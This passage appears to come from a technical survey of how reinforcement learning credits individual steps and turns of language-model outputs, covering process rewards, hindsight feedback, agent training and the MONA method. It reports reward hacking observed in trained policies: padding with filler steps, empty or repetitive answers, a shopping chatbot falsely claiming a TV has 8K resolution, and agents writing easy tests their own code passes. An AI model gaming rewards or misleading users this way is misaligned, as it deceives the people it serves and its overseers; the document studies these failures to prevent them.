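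A training step took 21.2 seconds, compared with 11.7 for ordinary PPO and 27.0 for SCAR. Scoring the altered sentences took most of the extra time, but it may not be necessary. When Chen and colleagues gave every sentence an equal share and still divided credit among tokens as before, the method beat ordinary PPO by 51.4% to 38.8%, close to the full version's result of 53.3% to 38.3%.

Some of S2T-RLHF's gain over ordinary PPO may come from how the final score reaches early tokens rather than from its use of sentences. At the listed setting of λ = 0.95, the final score fades before it reaches those tokens in ordinary PPO, while S2T-RLHF starts from an advantage for the whole response and applies it to every token. Running ordinary PPO with λ = 1 would separate the two effects, but Chen and colleagues do not report such a run.

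## Using step scores without rewarding padding

Process reward models score each step of a solution. Summing these scores as rewards during training encourages the same padding as summing prefix scores.

### Where step scores come from

The most direct labels come from people, who mark each step of a solution as correct or incorrect. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter process reward model on PRM800K, a public set of such labels for mathematics.

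*On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) labels steps using rollouts. A language model completes each partial solution eight times, and the latest step is labeled correct if any of the eight completions reaches the right answer. This test is lenient, because a step has about a 90% chance of being labeled correct even if each completion has only a 25% chance of succeeding.

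A human label describes the step itself, but a rollout label describes what a model can still achieve after it, so a wrong step can get a good rollout label if a later step repairs the mistake. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) uses a language model to look for such repairs and correct the labels.

In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) train a model without step labels, as with the implicit process rewards in the previous section. The model outputs an error probability after each step, and training compares a combination of these probabilities with the correctness of the final answer. When they used the highest probability as the combination, the model learned to judge only the complete solution and gave an uninformative value at every earlier step. They instead use a weighted average that favors the higher probabilities.

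Cheng and colleagues' model had an F1 score of 57.5 on ProcessBench, the error-finding test from the previous section. Math-Shepherd, a model of the same size trained on rollout labels, scored 31.5. The two started from different language models, so the labels may explain only part of the gap.

### What happens when the scores add up

Suppose the policy has to show that 91 is not prime and writes "91 = 3 × 31". The process reward model gives this decisive step 0.1. In another sample, the policy first writes five filler steps, such as "recall what a prime number is", which score 0.6 each:

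| Solution | Sum | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong factors | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Five filler steps, then wrong factors | 3.1 | 0.52 | 0.1 |
| Right factors, one step at 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The filler adds 3.0 to the sum, so the padded wrong solution scores higher than the correct one. Each step's return is its own score plus the scores of all later steps. The first filler step gets a return of 3.1, the next 2.5, and so on down to 0.1 for the wrong factors. If the filler comes after the wrong factors, the mistake gets a return of 3.1.

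Gao and colleagues saw padding when they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with PPO. A correct answer earned 5 points and each step earned up to 1, so five highly rated steps could earn as much as a correct answer. After one pass through the data, accuracy on the MATH problems was 11.2%, compared with 24.9% before training and 30.6% after training that rewarded only correct answers. One solution began with plausible steps such as "Understand pattern", which scored 0.98, and continued with steps of a single word or emoji, which still scored between 0.12 and 0.20. The solution's return was 146.42.

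Subtracting a constant from every step score, the per-step shift discussed earlier, only changes which filler steps raise the reward. Averaging the scores limits the total, but padding can still raise it, as the table shows. In *ScalePRM* (2025), the average step score made up 40% of the reward, and the policy learned to split simple arithmetic into many small steps. One problem took 19 steps after 80 training updates and 39 steps after 270.

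### Using the worst step instead

Cheng and colleagues replace the sum with the minimum in a method called PURE. If step $w$ has the lowest score of the $n$ steps, the return from step $t$ is

$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \dots, r_n) & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w \end{cases}$$

Every step up to the worst one gets the worst score, and the steps after it get nothing. To avoid rewriting the training code, they transform the scores first and then sum them as usual:

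$$r_i^* = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i$$

The fraction gives low scores more weight. As the temperature $T$ approaches 0, all the weight goes to the lowest-scoring step, and the ordinary sum of the transformed rewards becomes the minimum step score. The software puts each transformed reward on the last token of its step.

The following scores come from a training sample in which the model had to rotate a complex number. The first three steps plan the solution and the other six carry it out. The first two credit columns are Cheng and colleagues' figures, without a baseline or KL penalty. The last column is calculated from their formula with $T$ = 0.1, the value they used in their main experiments.

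| Step | Score | Credit, sum | Credit, T = 1 | Credit, T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 | −0.66 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 | −0.66 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 | −0.66 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 | −0.66 |
| 5 | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 | −0.66 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 | −0.58 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 | −0.01 |
| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

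Summing the step scores makes the planning steps more likely and the attempt to solve the problem less likely. The min-form makes every step of this wrong solution less likely. At $T = 0.1$, the credit is almost equal up to the worst step, so the method is closer to outcome supervision than one would expect from its use of step-by-step scores.

The transformed total is a weighted average of the scores, so it can never exceed the highest one. But it only approximates the minimum, so filler steps can still raise it. For the padded solution about 91, it is 0.12 at $T$ = 0.1 and 0.48 at $T$ = 1. With 100 filler steps instead of five, it would reach 0.30 even at $T$ = 0.1.

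### How well PURE worked

Cheng and colleagues trained three Qwen2.5 models on about 8,000 competition problems, with eight responses per problem and RLOO-style baselines. They compared process rewards alone, a verifier alone, and a mixture in which only a tenth of the problems had reference answers. These are the average accuracies on five math benchmarks:

| Starting model | Before training | Verifier only | Process rewards only | Mixture |
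|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

Training with summed step scores collapsed at step 25, with or without the verifier. By step 80, average accuracy was about 30, below the untrained model's 39.5. With the min-form, runs that used process rewards took about 30% as many steps as the verifier-only run to reach the same accuracy on one benchmark.

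The best result, 53.3, depends heavily on AMC23, a benchmark of 40 problems where the mixture scored 82.5 and the verifier-only model 60.0. Without AMC23, the mixture's lead for that model falls from 5 points to less than one. For the other two models, it stays at about 3.5 points. All these scores come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they don't reflect any training after it.

Cheng and colleagues describe three kinds of reward hacking:

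- **Planning without solving.** The sum favored highly rated planning steps, so the policy listed what it would do and never did the calculation.
- **One enormous step.** A baseline computed per step penalized responses with many steps. The policy stopped writing the blank lines that separate steps, so the reward model saw the whole response as one step. Computing the baseline per token fixed this.
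- **No solution at all.** The policy wrote "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing. The reward model reads from left to right and rated such text highly, because it could not tell that no solution would follow.

The last kind appeared with the min-form in every run that used process rewards alone, at about step 270 in one of them. Adding a step to a response can raise the sum of its step scores but never the minimum, so training on the minimum rewards leaving things out, and the safest response is a single harmless sentence. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) also found that training on a process reward model's minimum score led to minimal text that avoided errors by leaving out substance. In PURE's main experiments, reference answers for a tenth of the problems were enough to prevent this.

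Training on the mixture could still collapse. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the process rewards, long and highly repetitive responses that ended in the right answer began to appear at training step 361. The verifier marked them correct, and repeating a correct step does not lower the minimum step score. By training step 365, accuracy had dropped sharply. Giving repetitive responses a verifier reward of 0 helped little, because the policy switched to near-synonyms that the repetition detector missed.

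The temperature $T$ also affects accuracy, which was 45.6 at $T$ = 0.1 and 42.8 at both 0.01 and 1 in a test of 230 steps. But the scores listed for 0.1 are identical to those for process rewards alone in the main results, so one of the two sets may be mislabeled.

### When the worst step is the wrong measure

The minimum step score suits proofs well because one invalid step invalidates a proof. Jia, Fang and colleagues build their method on the same principle, that a solution is correct if and only if every step is correct.

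An essay with one dull paragraph is better than an essay with five, but both can have the same minimum score. If the reward is that minimum, improving any paragraph except the worst does not raise the reward. Some raters may judge a response by its worst error, as noted earlier, but a team should check this on its own labels before using the minimum for open-ended writing.

Solutions that recover from an error are a more serious problem. Suppose the policy writes "91 = 3 × 31", then "but 3 × 31 is 93", then "91 = 7 × 13", and the steps score 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9. The minimum is 0.1, the same as if the policy had stopped at the mistake. The two steps that repair the mistake get a return of 0, less than the 0.1 for the mistake itself. If wrong steps have negative scores, as in Cheng and colleagues' example, the mistake gets a lower return than the repair, but the repair steps still get 0.

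*Beyond the First Error* (2025) proposes step labels for solutions that make a mistake and later repair it. A step that builds on an earlier error counts as incorrect, while a step that corrects the error or starts a sound new approach counts as correct. The repair then gets a good score, but if the solution's score is the minimum of its step scores, the original mistake still determines it. To avoid this, one would also have to leave repaired mistakes out of the minimum.

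Real recoveries may be fairly rare. *First Try Matters* (2025) found that when reasoning models re-examine an answer, they mostly confirm it. In *FoE* (2026), 67.1% of the responses to errors in a model's first solution were true corrections and 32.4% were fake ones. True corrections were much less common in later solutions. The minimum step score would therefore misjudge only some solutions, but a policy could learn to correct itself from those solutions.

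### Rewarding progress

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, score a step by how much it changes the chance of reaching the right answer. They measure this chance under a separate policy, the prover, which takes over and completes the solution. The credit for a step is

$$Q^\pi(s_t, a_t) + \alpha\,\big[V^\mu(s_{t+1}) - V^\mu(s_t)\big]$$

where $Q^\pi$ is the current policy's chance of success after the step, $V^\mu$ is the prover's chance, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of progress. If the prover's chance goes from 0.5 to 0.3 after "91 = 3 × 31", to 0.6 after the policy notices the mistake, and to 1.0 after "7 × 13", the progress is −0.2, +0.3 and +0.4. Filler that leaves the chance unchanged gets 0.

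Using the current policy as its own prover adds nothing, because the extra term only makes the usual advantage larger. A prover can't distinguish good steps from bad if it is so weak that it fails from almost any step, or so strong that it succeeds from almost any step. Suppose a step raises the policy's chance of success from 10% to 20%. If the prover makes four attempts with the policy and succeeds when any of them is correct, its chance rises from 34% to 59%, a gain of 25 points. With 32 attempts, its chance rises from 97% to almost 100%, a gain of only 3 points.

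Each step gets credit only for its own progress. If training also added the progress of later steps, the terms would cancel as in potential-based shaping, and the prover would serve only as a baseline. Crediting steps separately lets the prover's estimates influence the policy. Setlur and colleagues' analysis therefore requires that the prover and the policy not differ too much in which steps they rate as good.

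For Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters trained on MATH, progress rewards gave over 7% higher accuracy than an outcome reward model alone and needed about a sixth as many training samples to match it. The 2-billion-parameter prover worked best for both models, although both soon outperformed it.

A policy rewarded for the prover's chance of success, rather than for the change in that chance, learned to open its answers with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". Rephrasing a problem doesn't help solve it, but the step earned a high reward when the prover's chance of success was already high and stayed high.

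### Clipping and differencing

Gao and colleagues tried two simpler corrections that keep the ordinary process reward model. Clip subtracts a threshold $\eta$ from each score and sets anything above 0 to 0:

$$r_k^{\text{clip}} = \min(r_k - \eta,\, 0)$$

With $\eta$ = 0.5, the five filler steps that scored 0.6 each get a reward of 0, and the wrong factors get −0.4. No step can earn a positive reward, so padding cannot raise a solution's total. However, a threshold above most scores would penalize most extra steps and favor very short solutions.

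Delta pays each step its own score minus the next step's score, and drops the process reward of the last step. When training sums these rewards, the later scores cancel, and the return from any step before the last is

$$\alpha\, r_k + \text{the reward for a correct final answer}$$

With Delta, five filler steps add no more to the total than one. But each step's own score stays in its credit and can change which step looks best, so Delta is not potential-based shaping. Opening with a filler step scored 0.6 still gets more reward than opening with a difficult step scored 0.1.

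Gao and colleagues' scores came from rollouts, so this credit closely resembles the credit that produced "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". They did not report that failure. PPO's value model may have helped prevent it by subtracting the score expected at each point.

| Reward | MATH accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 30.58 |
| With summed process rewards, after one pass | 11.16 |
| With Clip | 30.30 |
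| With Delta | 30.68 |
| With Clip and Delta | 31.44 |

Both corrections prevented the collapse, but adding process rewards then changed accuracy by only −0.4 to +0.9 points compared with the verifier alone, across six models that always chose the most likely token. When the researchers sampled answers instead, the gains were 0.4 to 1.8 points.

### Tying step credit to final success

In Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, the step rewards come from comparing the policy's own successes and failures. The method, iStar, trains an implicit process reward model on pairs of attempts, with the previous version of the policy as the reference model. Steps typical of successful attempts score high. The credit for a step is then

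$$A = A_{\text{attempt}} + \alpha A_{\text{step}}$$

The first term compares the attempt's final result with those of other attempts at the same task. The second compares the step's reward with the rewards of all other steps in those attempts. Step rewards don't accumulate over later steps, so later padding adds nothing to an early step's reward. The implicit reward model also keeps training on new attempts, so if padding starts to appear mainly in failed attempts, the reward for it should fall.

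The formula does not gate step credit by final success, although Liu and colleagues describe it that way. A failed attempt with a first term of −1 can contain a step with a second term of +1.5, and that step becomes more likely. Reinforcing the step is useful if it was good, but it leaves room for reward hacking.

On WebShop, a simulated online store, RLOO with iStar succeeded in 86.5% of tasks, compared with 77.4% for RLOO alone. On a visual puzzle game, the figures were 91.7% and 86.3%. In difficult simulated conversations with GPT-4o, adding iStar to GRPO raised a Llama model's goal score from 6.68 to 7.16. This is a gain of 0.48 points on a 10-point scale, not the 48% increase the paper reports.

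Step rewards helped more when Liu and colleagues computed separate advantages for the step rewards and the final reward than when they added the rewards together first. WebShop success was 89.1% with separate advantages, 81.3% with summed rewards, and 76.6% with no step rewards. Each figure comes from a single run.

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter rule, in which the final answer overrides the step scores. A correct answer earns 1.0, and a known near miss earns 0.6. Step scores count only for other answers, and a response that goes in circles without reaching the correct answer loses 0.3.

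### How the failures look in a run

The most useful precaution is to log a checked outcome for some problems, even if training doesn't use it. Cheng and colleagues did this in their runs with process rewards alone, and the hacking showed up as a rising process reward and a sharply falling verifier reward. Other measurements help identify the cause:

| Failure | What the logs show |
|---|---|
| Padding | Step count and length rise while accuracy falls |
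| Splitting steps | The same problems take more and more steps |
| Planning without solving | More responses end without an answer |
| One enormous step | Steps per response fall to one, and that step gets very long |
| No solution | Length falls toward zero while the process reward stays high |
| Repetition | Truncated or repetitive responses appear among those marked correct |

Agents can fail in a similar way by gathering evidence without finishing the task. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026), a video-editing agent's process reward kept rising after update 30 while its outcome reward fell. The agent kept calling tools but often stopped before committing to a result. Lowering the process reward's weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 reduced the problem. The final score was 0.568, about the same as the 0.559 from training on outcomes alone.

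## Crediting a response for what happens in later turns

People usually rate a response as soon as they have read it, but much of its benefit or harm comes later. Advice on which television to buy proves good or bad after the purchase, and a clarifying question helps only if the answer leads to a better result. The rater has to guess the outcome, so the reward model learns to predict that guess.

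A rater's wrong guess about later turns does more harm than a value model's wrong prediction. At λ = 1 the value model's errors average out, but the rater's guess is part of the score, so the policy can raise the score by making the guess more favorable.

### Rating after the outcome

*RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation; Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) simulates the outcome before asking for a rating. The main setting is an online store with three options for each product. The chatbot sees a table of prices and features, but the customer has to ask about them. Buying nothing is worth 0, buying an item without the feature the customer needs is worth −1, and buying a suitable item is worth the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid.

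In one example, the customer wants the cheapest television with 8K resolution. Option A has it for $1,860 and option C has it for $1,438. Option B costs $1,010, but the table doesn't specify its resolution. A model trained on immediate ratings told the customer that B had 8K resolution, and the customer chose B. If the customer rates the conversation before the television arrives, they have good reason to rate it highly, because B seems to offer the same feature for $428 less than C. The model trained with hindsight recommended C.

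Hindsight simulation adds one step to the usual collection of preferences:

1. A simulated customer talks to two chatbots and decides what to buy from each.
2. A world model, here a language model that predicts consequences, simulates whether each purchase meets the customer's needs.
3. The customer learns the outcomes and says which service was better.
4. PPO or DPO trains the chatbot on these comparisons as usual.

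Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters served as customer, judge and world model, and produced 10,000 training comparisons for each setting. The world model can predict outcomes without seeing the chatbot's text, so the chatbot can't change a prediction by praising a product. The predictions may still be wrong, which can teach the chatbot to recommend the wrong products.

The table shows results for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, with the simulated customer's satisfaction rescaled to run from −1 to 1:

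| Algorithm | Feedback | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | After the outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | After the outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |

With immediate feedback, customers were almost perfectly satisfied but would have done better to buy nothing. The world model didn't need to be large, since PPO still reached a utility of 0.12 when the 7-billion-parameter assistant's own model simulated the outcomes.

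Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama 3 8B, both trained with DPO, on 200 people. Each person received a shopping task, asked the chatbot about the products, made a decision, and gave a rating both before and after learning the outcome.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome, 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome, 1 to 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
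| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The ratings before the outcome are almost equal, so a team that collected only those would have seen no difference between the two chatbots.

Hindsight feedback can reflect only what the simulation reveals. In most of these experiments, customers learned only about the item they bought. One customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks, which A offered for $950 and B for $770. The hindsight-trained model called A the only suitable option. The purchase is worth 0.81, but the customer sees a dishwasher with the right racks and has no reason to complain. Showing customers the whole table would expose the omission, but few real decisions come with such a table.

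The simulation also has to run long enough. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and each step counts 10% less than the one before, a bound in the paper implies that events after 20 steps can change the comparison by up to 1.1, and events after 50 steps by up to 0.05.

### Scoring a reply by the conversation that follows

In a longer conversation, the result also depends on what the user writes next. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, score each reply by the average result of the conversations that could follow it:

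$$\text{MR}(m_j) = \mathbb{E}\big[R^*(\text{conversation so far},\ m_j,\ \text{later turns})\big]$$

Here $m_j$ is the reply in turn $j$ and $R^*$ is a score for the conversation. This is a value estimated from rollouts, as in VinePPO, except that GPT-4o-mini writes part of each rollout, playing a user with a goal that the assistant doesn't see. $R^*$ is a task score plus a language model's rating of how engaging the conversation was, minus a length penalty of up to 1. Because these scores are values, they shouldn't be added up over turns.

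A coding example shows why later turns matter. The user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. The untrained model immediately writes code that also removes punctuation and common words, which the user didn't request. CollabLLM first replies with a question about these choices. A judge of helpfulness rates the immediate code higher. A score for correct code gives both replies 0, since one contains wrong code and the other contains none. When the scoring includes two or three simulated later turns, the question scores much higher.

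The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B in several ways. These are the results for the version that used DPO and kept simulating new conversations during training:

| Measure | Untrained | Prompted to ask questions | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of document to the target | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Code that passes its tests, % | 9.3 | 11.0 | 13.0 |
| Correct math answers, % | 11.0 | 12.5 | 16.5 |
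| Interactivity when writing documents | 46 | 62 | 92 |

The paper's headline gain of 18.5% in task performance is an average of relative gains over the prompted model. The absolute gains are 1.8, 2.0 and 4.0 points. Interactivity rose much more, but the training reward included a rating of interactivity.

Wu and colleagues also had 201 people write a document with one of the three assistants. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with CollabLLM than with the untrained model, and people took 10.4% less time. Some complained that CollabLLM asked for information they had already given. It also asked unnecessary questions in a test on a different task. It asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, compared with 16% for the untrained model, but also on 28% of clear ones, compared with 10%.

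### Comparing whole conversations

Another approach is to judge which of two complete conversations is better instead of scoring single replies. Shani, Lang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* that a rater can't tell whether a clarifying question was better than a direct answer without seeing how the user reacts. Similarly, a car dealer's high opening price may look like a mistake until the sale closes.

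The preference then acts as a terminal reward for the conversation. The value model makes one prediction per turn instead of one per token. GAE propagates the reward back from turn to turn, and all tokens in a turn get the same credit.

In their main experiment, a teacher model explains a topic to a student model with its own preferred way of learning. The single-turn baseline learned from comparisons of two replies at the same point, which a judge rated by their likely effect on the whole conversation. The researchers also tested multi-turn preference optimization (MTPO), which has no fixed reward model. It scores a conversation by how likely a preference model is to prefer it to the current policy's other conversations. The table shows how often Gemini Ultra preferred the first method in each row, using MTPO's stronger variant:

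| Comparison | 770 million parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-turn RLHF over single-turn RLHF | 54.8% | 82.0% |
| MTPO over single-turn RLHF | 72.3% | 95.1% |
| MTPO over multi-turn RLHF | 71.2% | 86.1% |

Another baseline continued the conversation after each of two replies and compared the endings, so its preference labels did not depend on guessing where each reply would lead. Multi-turn RLHF still beat it in 59% of comparisons when a smaller model was the judge. Shani and colleagues suggest that these labels go out of date because they reflect how the old policy would have continued the conversation. The online versions of CollabLLM avoid this problem by simulating new conversations during training.

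### When the simulated user is wrong

No human preferences went into the teaching experiment, and CollabLLM and RLHS also trained on simulated people. The credit a reply gets is therefore accurate only if the simulated user behaves like real ones. If the simulated user patiently answers every question while real users give up, training will give questions too much credit. The complaints about CollabLLM fit this explanation, though they don't prove it. A policy can also exploit quirks in a simulated user, just as it can exploit quirks in a reward model.

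In ten shopping scenarios, Liang and colleagues compared their simulated customer with 30 people per scenario. It preferred the same store as the majority in every scenario, and its purchases matched people's 95% of the time. But shopping for one required feature has a clear right answer, so it is easier to simulate than people's reactions to an essay draft or career advice. A team with logs of real conversations can check whether its simulated user corrects the assistant, ignores a question or leaves as often as real users do at the same point.

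Even if the simulation is accurate, crediting a response for later turns also rewards the policy for influencing what the user does next, including by manipulation. This risk is one reason to consider methods such as MONA that limit how far back later rewards are credited.

### Credit for an agent's turns

An agent's later turns contain tool results or web pages instead of a user's messages. Zhang describes two levels of credit assignment here, first identifying which turn mattered and then which tokens within it. Many methods do only the first and give every token in a turn the same credit. This is probably good enough when turns are short, for the same reason that equal credit works for ordinary chat replies. In the experiments below, each turn has at most 512 tokens.

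Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, find turn-level credit without a value model or extra rollouts. Their method, GiGPO, uses the fact that several attempts at the same task often pass through the same state, such as a page of search results. It compares the actions that different attempts took there:

$$A_t = A^{\text{attempt}} + \omega\,A^{\text{step}}_t$$

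The first term is GRPO's credit for the whole attempt. The second is the return from this step onward, minus the average return of all actions taken from the same state. Feng and colleagues set the weight ω to 1. The step returns use a discount factor, so an action that leads to success sooner gets more credit.

Their example comes from WebShop, the simulated store from the iStar experiments. One attempt opens the wrong item on a results page, goes back, opens the right one and buys it. Another goes to the next page and never finds the item. With a discount factor of 0.95 and no division by the standard deviation, the credits are:

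| Action on the results page | Steps before success | Return | Step credit | Total credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the wrong item | 3 | 0.86 | +0.25 | +0.75 |
| Open the right item | 1 | 0.95 | +0.35 | +0.85 |
| Go to the next page | Never succeeds | 0 | −0.60 | −1.10 |

The ranking is right, but opening the wrong item still gets strongly positive credit because the attempt recovered. It gets less credit than opening the right item only because of the discount. Its credit would fall if other attempts opened the wrong item and bought it.

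Feng and colleagues tested GiGPO on WebShop and on ALFWorld, a text version of household tasks with up to 50 steps. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with GiGPO completed 90.2% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 77.6% for GRPO and 80.4% for PPO. On WebShop, the success rates were 75.2%, 66.1% and 68.7%, respectively. The grouping added about half a second to a six-minute training iteration.

GiGPO depends on states that recur. In ALFWorld, more than 65% of states recurred, partly because untrained agents go in circles. If no state recurs, the step term is zero and GiGPO becomes GRPO.

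### Asking a decision model about each step

GRPO learns almost nothing about a task if every attempt at it fails. In the first iteration of an experiment in *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (Fan, Zheng and colleagues, December 2026), every attempt failed on 9 of 16 ALFWorld tasks and 14 of 16 WebShop tasks. The paper scores each step using Jev 1.13, a general-purpose decision model that answers yes-or-no questions with a probability. The researchers ask it whether the step made progress toward completing the task.

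The probability $p_t$ then becomes a credit that they add to the ordinary advantage:

$$A_t = A^{\text{RL}}_t + w\,\frac{p_t - \mu}{\max(\sigma,\ 0.1)}$$

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores over all steps of all attempts at the task. If the mean is 0.15 and the standard deviation is 0.2, a step that scores 0.45 gets +1.5 and one that scores 0.05 gets −0.5, even if every attempt failed. As in iStar, step scores don't accumulate over later steps.

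The table shows success rates for a 1.5-billion-parameter policy without and with the added credit. GraphGPO is related to GiGPO and builds a graph of the visited states.

| Base method | ALFWorld, familiar rooms | ALFWorld, new rooms | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 66.3 → 90.0 | 63.7 → 92.9 | 59.1 → 72.2 |
| GiGPO | 86.3 → 91.3 | 86.6 → 93.5 | 66.1 → 69.6 |
| GraphGPO | 88.6 → 94.0 | 88.3 → 93.6 | 73.8 → 75.9 |

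The gains are large over GRPO but smaller and less consistent over methods that already assigned credit to each step. Adding the new credit to GiGPO lowered success on household tasks with two objects from 81.1% to 67.8%. Most of WebShop's test goals also appeared in training. On those that did not, success rose from 69.2% with GRPO to 77.0% with the new credit, based on one run each.

The scores need a suitable baseline. In WebShop, an untrained agent usually buys the wrong product, so buying scored 0.08 on average, while searching scored 0.46. Comparing all steps with one average taught the agent to browse rather than buy, and purchases fell from 39 to 23 in 128 attempts within three iterations. Fan and colleagues fixed this by comparing each step only with steps of the same kind, such as one purchase with other purchases.

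A simple rule could not replace the decision model. When the rule gave a score of 1 to every step that had an effect and wasn't a repeat, the agent spent more of its time looking around and checking its inventory. After 60 iterations it succeeded in 11.4% of tasks in familiar rooms, compared with 37.1% for plain GRPO and 72.1% with the decision model.

The title overstates these results, which cover two environments and one small policy. The step credit can also change which policy training converges to. The questions contain a lot of advice as well. In ALFWorld, the decision model is told to count a visit to an unsearched place as progress and a needless return as no progress. With an alternative wording, success in new rooms after 60 iterations was 77.1% instead of 82.9%. The added cost of an ALFWorld run is small, at about $19, and the added time is less than 2% of the training time.

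### Random, hidden and irreversible environments

Calling a tool, unlike appending a token, can have a random result. When it does, the change in value reflects luck as well as the agent's choice. Suppose a search finds the needed document half the time. The chance of completing the task is 0.5 before the search, and afterwards it is 0.9 if the search found the document and 0.1 if it didn't. The same query then gets a credit of +0.4 or −0.4, although its average effect is zero.

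A value model can reduce this noise by predicting the value at the end of the agent's turn, before the result arrives. That value is still 0.5, so the query gets no credit, and any change once the result arrives counts as luck. GRPO and GiGPO can only average out that luck over more attempts.

Hidden information causes errors that more attempts may not remove. WebShop's page text doesn't show which size or color the agent has selected. If GiGPO matched states by that text alone, it would treat buying the right size and buying the wrong size as the same action in the same state. *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026) formulates GiGPO with an explicit function that decides when two states count as the same, which makes clear that the matching rule is a design choice. A strict rule finds few matches, while a loose one compares actions taken in different situations.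 Zhang proves that, in the worst case, the recorded text is consistent with both a helpful action and a harmful one.

Some environments can't be returned to an earlier point, such as before an agent sent an email or talked to a real user, so rollouts can't start from the middle of a task. A value model, GiGPO and a decision model can all learn from past attempts, but they never observe what a different action would have led to. Even where restarts are possible, they may be inexact, so Zhang recommends repeating the same restart to measure how much the results vary. If the average results differ by 0.1 between restarts that should be identical, an estimated credit of 0.05 can't be distinguished from noise.

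## Limiting how far later rewards reach back

Most of the methods so far are designed to carry a later reward back to the actions that earned it. If the reward is flawed, they also credit the actions that set up the flaw. Suppose a coding agent writes tests for a program, then writes the program, and is rewarded for the share of its own tests that the program passes. If that reward reaches back to the test-writing step, training favors easy tests.

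In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) call this multi-step reward hacking, which they define as an undesired strategy that earns a high return and needs at least two steps, none of which would be enough alone. Each step can look harmless, since the easy tests are correct and the program passes them. Single-step reward hacking needs only one action, as when a chatbot agrees with a user's mistaken belief.

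Developers usually deal with reward hacking by noticing the bad behavior and changing the reward, which works only if someone notices. Another common proposal is to score intermediate steps as well. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that rewarding only the final state leaves earlier steps unconstrained. But step scores don't solve the problem if earlier steps are still credited with later rewards. A model that writes tests and then a program can still get more total reward by writing tests that score slightly lower, if those tests let the program score much higher.

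### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

MONA stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the action that maximizes the current reward plus the expected later ones:

$$r(s_t,a_t) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=t+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-t}\, r(s_j,a_j)\Big]$$

MONA replaces the sum over later rewards with an overseer's judgement:

$$r^I(s_t,a_t) + r^A(s_t,a_t)$$

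Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward, and $r^A$ is the approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person, a reward model or another language model, and its estimate can account for predicted effects any number of steps ahead. But the approval must not depend on what actually happened after the action.

A step here is usually a turn of dialogue or a tool call, not a token. To implement MONA, Farquhar and colleagues cut each recorded episode into one-step episodes, add the approval to the reward, and run the usual policy gradient update. This is equivalent to a discount factor of 0 between steps. Setting λ to 0 in GAE is not equivalent, because the value model still learns to predict later rewards, and its predictions affect the advantages of earlier steps. Within a step, the reward depends on all the tokens,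 so the earlier methods for dividing credit among tokens still apply.

Approvals, like other forward-looking scores, should not be added up over steps. Like TAMER, MONA optimizes each step only for its immediate score, but it does so to prevent reward hacking. Single-turn RLHF has almost the same structure, because it trains each reply only on its own immediate rating. The multi-turn methods in the previous section lack this protection.

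### A two-step example

Suppose a policy must write tests for a function that sorts a list, and then write the function. A rater scores the tests from 0 to 1, and training multiplies this score by 0.1. The function then earns a reward equal to the share of the tests it passes. The policy is still learning, so when it writes thorough tests, its functions pass only 70% of them. In another attempt, it writes the same easy test ten times, using a list that is already sorted, and a function that returns its input unchanged.

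| Tests | Test reward | Program reward | Return | Ordinary credit for the tests | MONA credit for the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.09 | 0.70 | 0.79 | −0.145 | +0.005 |
| One easy test, ten times | 0.08 | 1.00 | 1.08 | +0.145 | −0.005 |

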